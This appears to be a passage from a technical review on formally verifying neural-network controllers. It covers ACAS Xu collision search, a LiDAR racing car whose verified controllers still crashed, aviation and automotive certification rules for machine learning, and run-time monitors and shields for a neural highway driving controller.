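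The search rounds only the network's input and keeps the aircraft's motion exact, so it avoids the extra states that reachability analysis adds when it expands a set to whole cells.

It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

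The aircraft that turned back into danger also shows a weakness in the usual evaluation, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can reduce the total and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Random simulation was much less effective than the backward search at finding the faults. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes converged, the average was 0.07, so about 93 per cent of such batches would contain none. In those encounters, the simulations found no collision in which the system's own aircraft was flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

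Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and finer rounding, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proof applies only to the system with rounding, so it would cover a real aircraft's controller only if engineers installed the rounding step in front of the networks, and only under the favourable assumptions.

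The factor of 1,000 describes how far the networks compress a policy, the table that assigns advice to each situation. It is not a compression ratio in the sense used for abstract models, because the networks do not merge any states of the aircraft. But the same reasoning applies when states are merged, since small one-step errors do not guarantee a small error over a whole run, just as correct single decisions do not guarantee a safe encounter. A collision in the original system shows that the system is unsafe, however crude the model that led to it, whereas a proof of safety is only as reliable as the link between the model and the system.

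### A verified model and a physical car

A proof can also fail because the model of the environment is wrong. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested this with a small racing car that steers through hallways using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They trained 12 neural controllers, each using 21 beams, and tried to prove that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall during a seven-second run around a corner.

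The verification tool divided the possible starting positions into ranges 0.5 centimetres wide and used narrower ones if the proof failed. It verified ten of the 12 controllers. Each of the 12 then drove the physical car ten times in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the same hallway without the covers. The table groups their results.

| Verification result | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
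|---|---|---|---|
| Verified with 0.5 cm ranges | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Verified with 0.2 cm ranges | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not verified | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the reflective surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 with them uncovered, although in the model they never came near a wall. A LiDAR beam that hits a reflective surface may not return to the sensor, and the car then registers open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues had checked their LiDAR model and found that over 90 per cent of measurements were within 5 centimetres of its predictions. But this check included only beams that had not been reflected away, so it could not reveal the fault that caused the crashes.

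The paper concludes that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real environment resembles the model. The figures for the covered hallway support a weaker conclusion, since the two unverified controllers did as well as the others. In the uncovered hallway, the seven controllers that were easiest to verify did better. However, six of the seven came from the same training algorithm, which may explain the difference. The seventh was safe in only two of ten runs.

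The crashes helped to improve the model. Ivanov and colleagues simulated four controllers again with five beams missing near the corner, and the controllers were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of runs. In the real uncovered hallway, the same controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The researchers could not train a controller that handled the missing beams, and left that problem to future work. The intervals for perception errors that Peper and colleagues later developed could include such faults, but only if the faults occur in the test data.

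### What current rules require

Aviation already has rules for formal evidence about software. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, adapts the main aviation software standards to formal methods. According to NASA, it lets applicants earn certification credit for formal methods without having to justify them as an alternative to the usual methods.

In 2010, Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the group that drafted the supplement, described its planned contents in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. They explain that an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it may not be true". A weighted-average model does not meet this standard, since it underestimated collisions in Nie and colleagues' intersection task.

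The draft guidance also required engineers to verify every assumption behind an analysis. If they proved a property of the source code, they also had to show that it still held in the code that runs on the aircraft. An abstract model needs a similar argument that its properties carry over to the concrete system. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory in any case.

These rules were written for conventional software. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects of machine learning. Applicants must give measurable bounds on how well a network performs beyond its training data, and test it on independent data that reflect real operation. They must also show that converting the trained network for use on board does not degrade its behaviour. At first,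 EASA will accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none in components with the two highest assurance levels, A and B. Its guidance does not yet fully cover reinforcement learning, which produced most of the driving controllers in the verification studies.

In a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA found that formal methods can help to show that a neural network is stable, robust and behaves as intended. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. Because this network does not control anything, the project did not have to determine how accurate a closed-loop model must be.

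In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to specific areas of aviation. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA calls for performance monitoring and for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. This matches the condition that a model must be valid where the system operates.

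ED-324/ARP6983, an international standard for machine learning in aviation, is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning. The first edition will cover only the lower assurance levels C and D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will require engineers to check that the network keeps its trained performance once it is part of the larger system. That check measures the difference between two versions of a controller, and a model of the surroundings would need its own validation.

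The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished system. The FAA expects applicants to provide evidence of a network's expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes and the completeness of its data. An average error could be only one part of that evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its evidence is sufficient, including any evidence from an abstract model. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* describes simulation as essential to assurance under this specification, so the argument must also cover the simulator's accuracy.

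### Why approximate measures are still useful

If engineers accepted only sound methods, they would have no formal evidence for many controllers. The tool that verified the racing car could handle about 40 LiDAR beams, but the real sensor has 1,081. Bacci and Parker's cruise-control proofs covered only seven steps. Even when a sound method finishes, its interval may be too wide to show whether the system meets the requirement.

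Approximate methods can be much faster. An earlier sound analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system took 227 hours of processor time for one pair of aircraft speeds. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran checked the larger ACAS Xu networks in 61 seconds by rounding the state. Their method also produces collisions that engineers can replay, whereas an unsafe path in an overestimated reachable set may not exist in the real system.

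Before engineers make the final safety argument, measured gaps help them choose between models, decide which cells to split and select situations to test.

Less rigorous evidence may be enough when a mistake has minor consequences. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance based on the network's design, training data and test results. The pilot makes the final decision, and the function has a low assurance level, D. The same evidence would not be enough for a network that steers an aircraft away from a collision by itself.

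### Checking the model's assumptions at run time

A proof usually relies on assumptions, for example about how hard the car ahead can brake. A *run-time monitor* checks such assumptions while the system operates and can override the controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this approach to a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway.

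They first proved safety for a whole family of controllers instead of one network. Their introductory example is a car that must keep its position $p$ above zero and chooses a new velocity $v$ at least every $T$ seconds. Any velocity with $p+Tv>0$ is safe until the next choice. At 10 metres with $T=0.5$, any velocity above −20 metres per second is safe. If the controller meets this condition every time, the position stays positive forever, so the proof needs no time limit and no error builds up.

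For a car that follows another, the condition compares where the two would stop if both braked. Let $x_e$ and $v_e$ be the position and speed of the controlled car, and $x_o$ and $v_o$ those of the car ahead. The controlled car can always brake with at least deceleration $b$, the car ahead brakes with at most $B$, and both have length $L$. Braking keeps the cars apart if

$$x_e+\frac{v_e^2}{2b}+L<x_o+\frac{v_o^2}{2B}.$$

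Actions other than braking need more room, because the car may have to wait up to $T$ seconds to brake. For example, suppose both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second, with $b=5$, $B=8$ and $T=1$. Braking is safe if the positions are more than 39 metres apart. Keeping the same speed requires 69 metres, and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared requires 104.

Software can check these conditions at every step without analysing the network. Prebet and colleagues tested two ways of responding to an unsafe choice. A monitor replaces it with a fallback action, which is braking when the other car is ahead. A *shield* picks the network's highest-rated action among those proved safe. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated runs for each combination.

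| Behaviour of the car ahead | Measure | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for the simulator | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reward | 17.6 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| Emergency braking | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reward | 5.4 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

The network's clean record in normal traffic was misleading because cars in this simulator rarely brake hard. A zero-failure bound from those runs would not have covered emergency braking. Prebet and colleagues also verified the network directly and found 14,917 input regions with unsafe decisions. Starting from examples in these regions, they produced 538 crashes even in normal traffic.

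A second network, trained in traffic with frequent emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead. But verification found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced thousands of crashes. In a few of these crashes, the controlled car had braked early enough according to the proof. At least some of those few disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps, so the error was in the simulator.

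A second kind of monitor checks whether the surroundings behave as the proof assumes. This was difficult because the simulator often differed from the model. In its default configuration, for instance, a braking command could make the car speed up. Prebet and colleagues changed that configuration and retrained the network, but other differences remained. A strict check would have switched off the shield in most situations, so they checked only whether the cars were in a state from which the proof guarantees safety. The absence of crashes is therefore good experimental evidence, but the proof does not fully cover the simulator.

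The same idea applies to an interval model. If the system makes a transition whose upper probability limit in the model is 0, a monitor can detect at once that the model is wrong. But detecting that a probability has moved outside its interval takes many observations, and by then the system may already have crashed. Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence.

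A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. The highway proof excludes starting states from which a crash is unavoidable, and in the ACAS Xu encounter with the fast intruder, a warning at the edge of the operating range might have come too late. Sensor faults can also defeat a monitor. If the racing car's monitor had used the same LiDAR as its controller, a missing beam would have caused both to register a nearby wall as open space, so the monitor would need a separate way to determine the distance to the wall.
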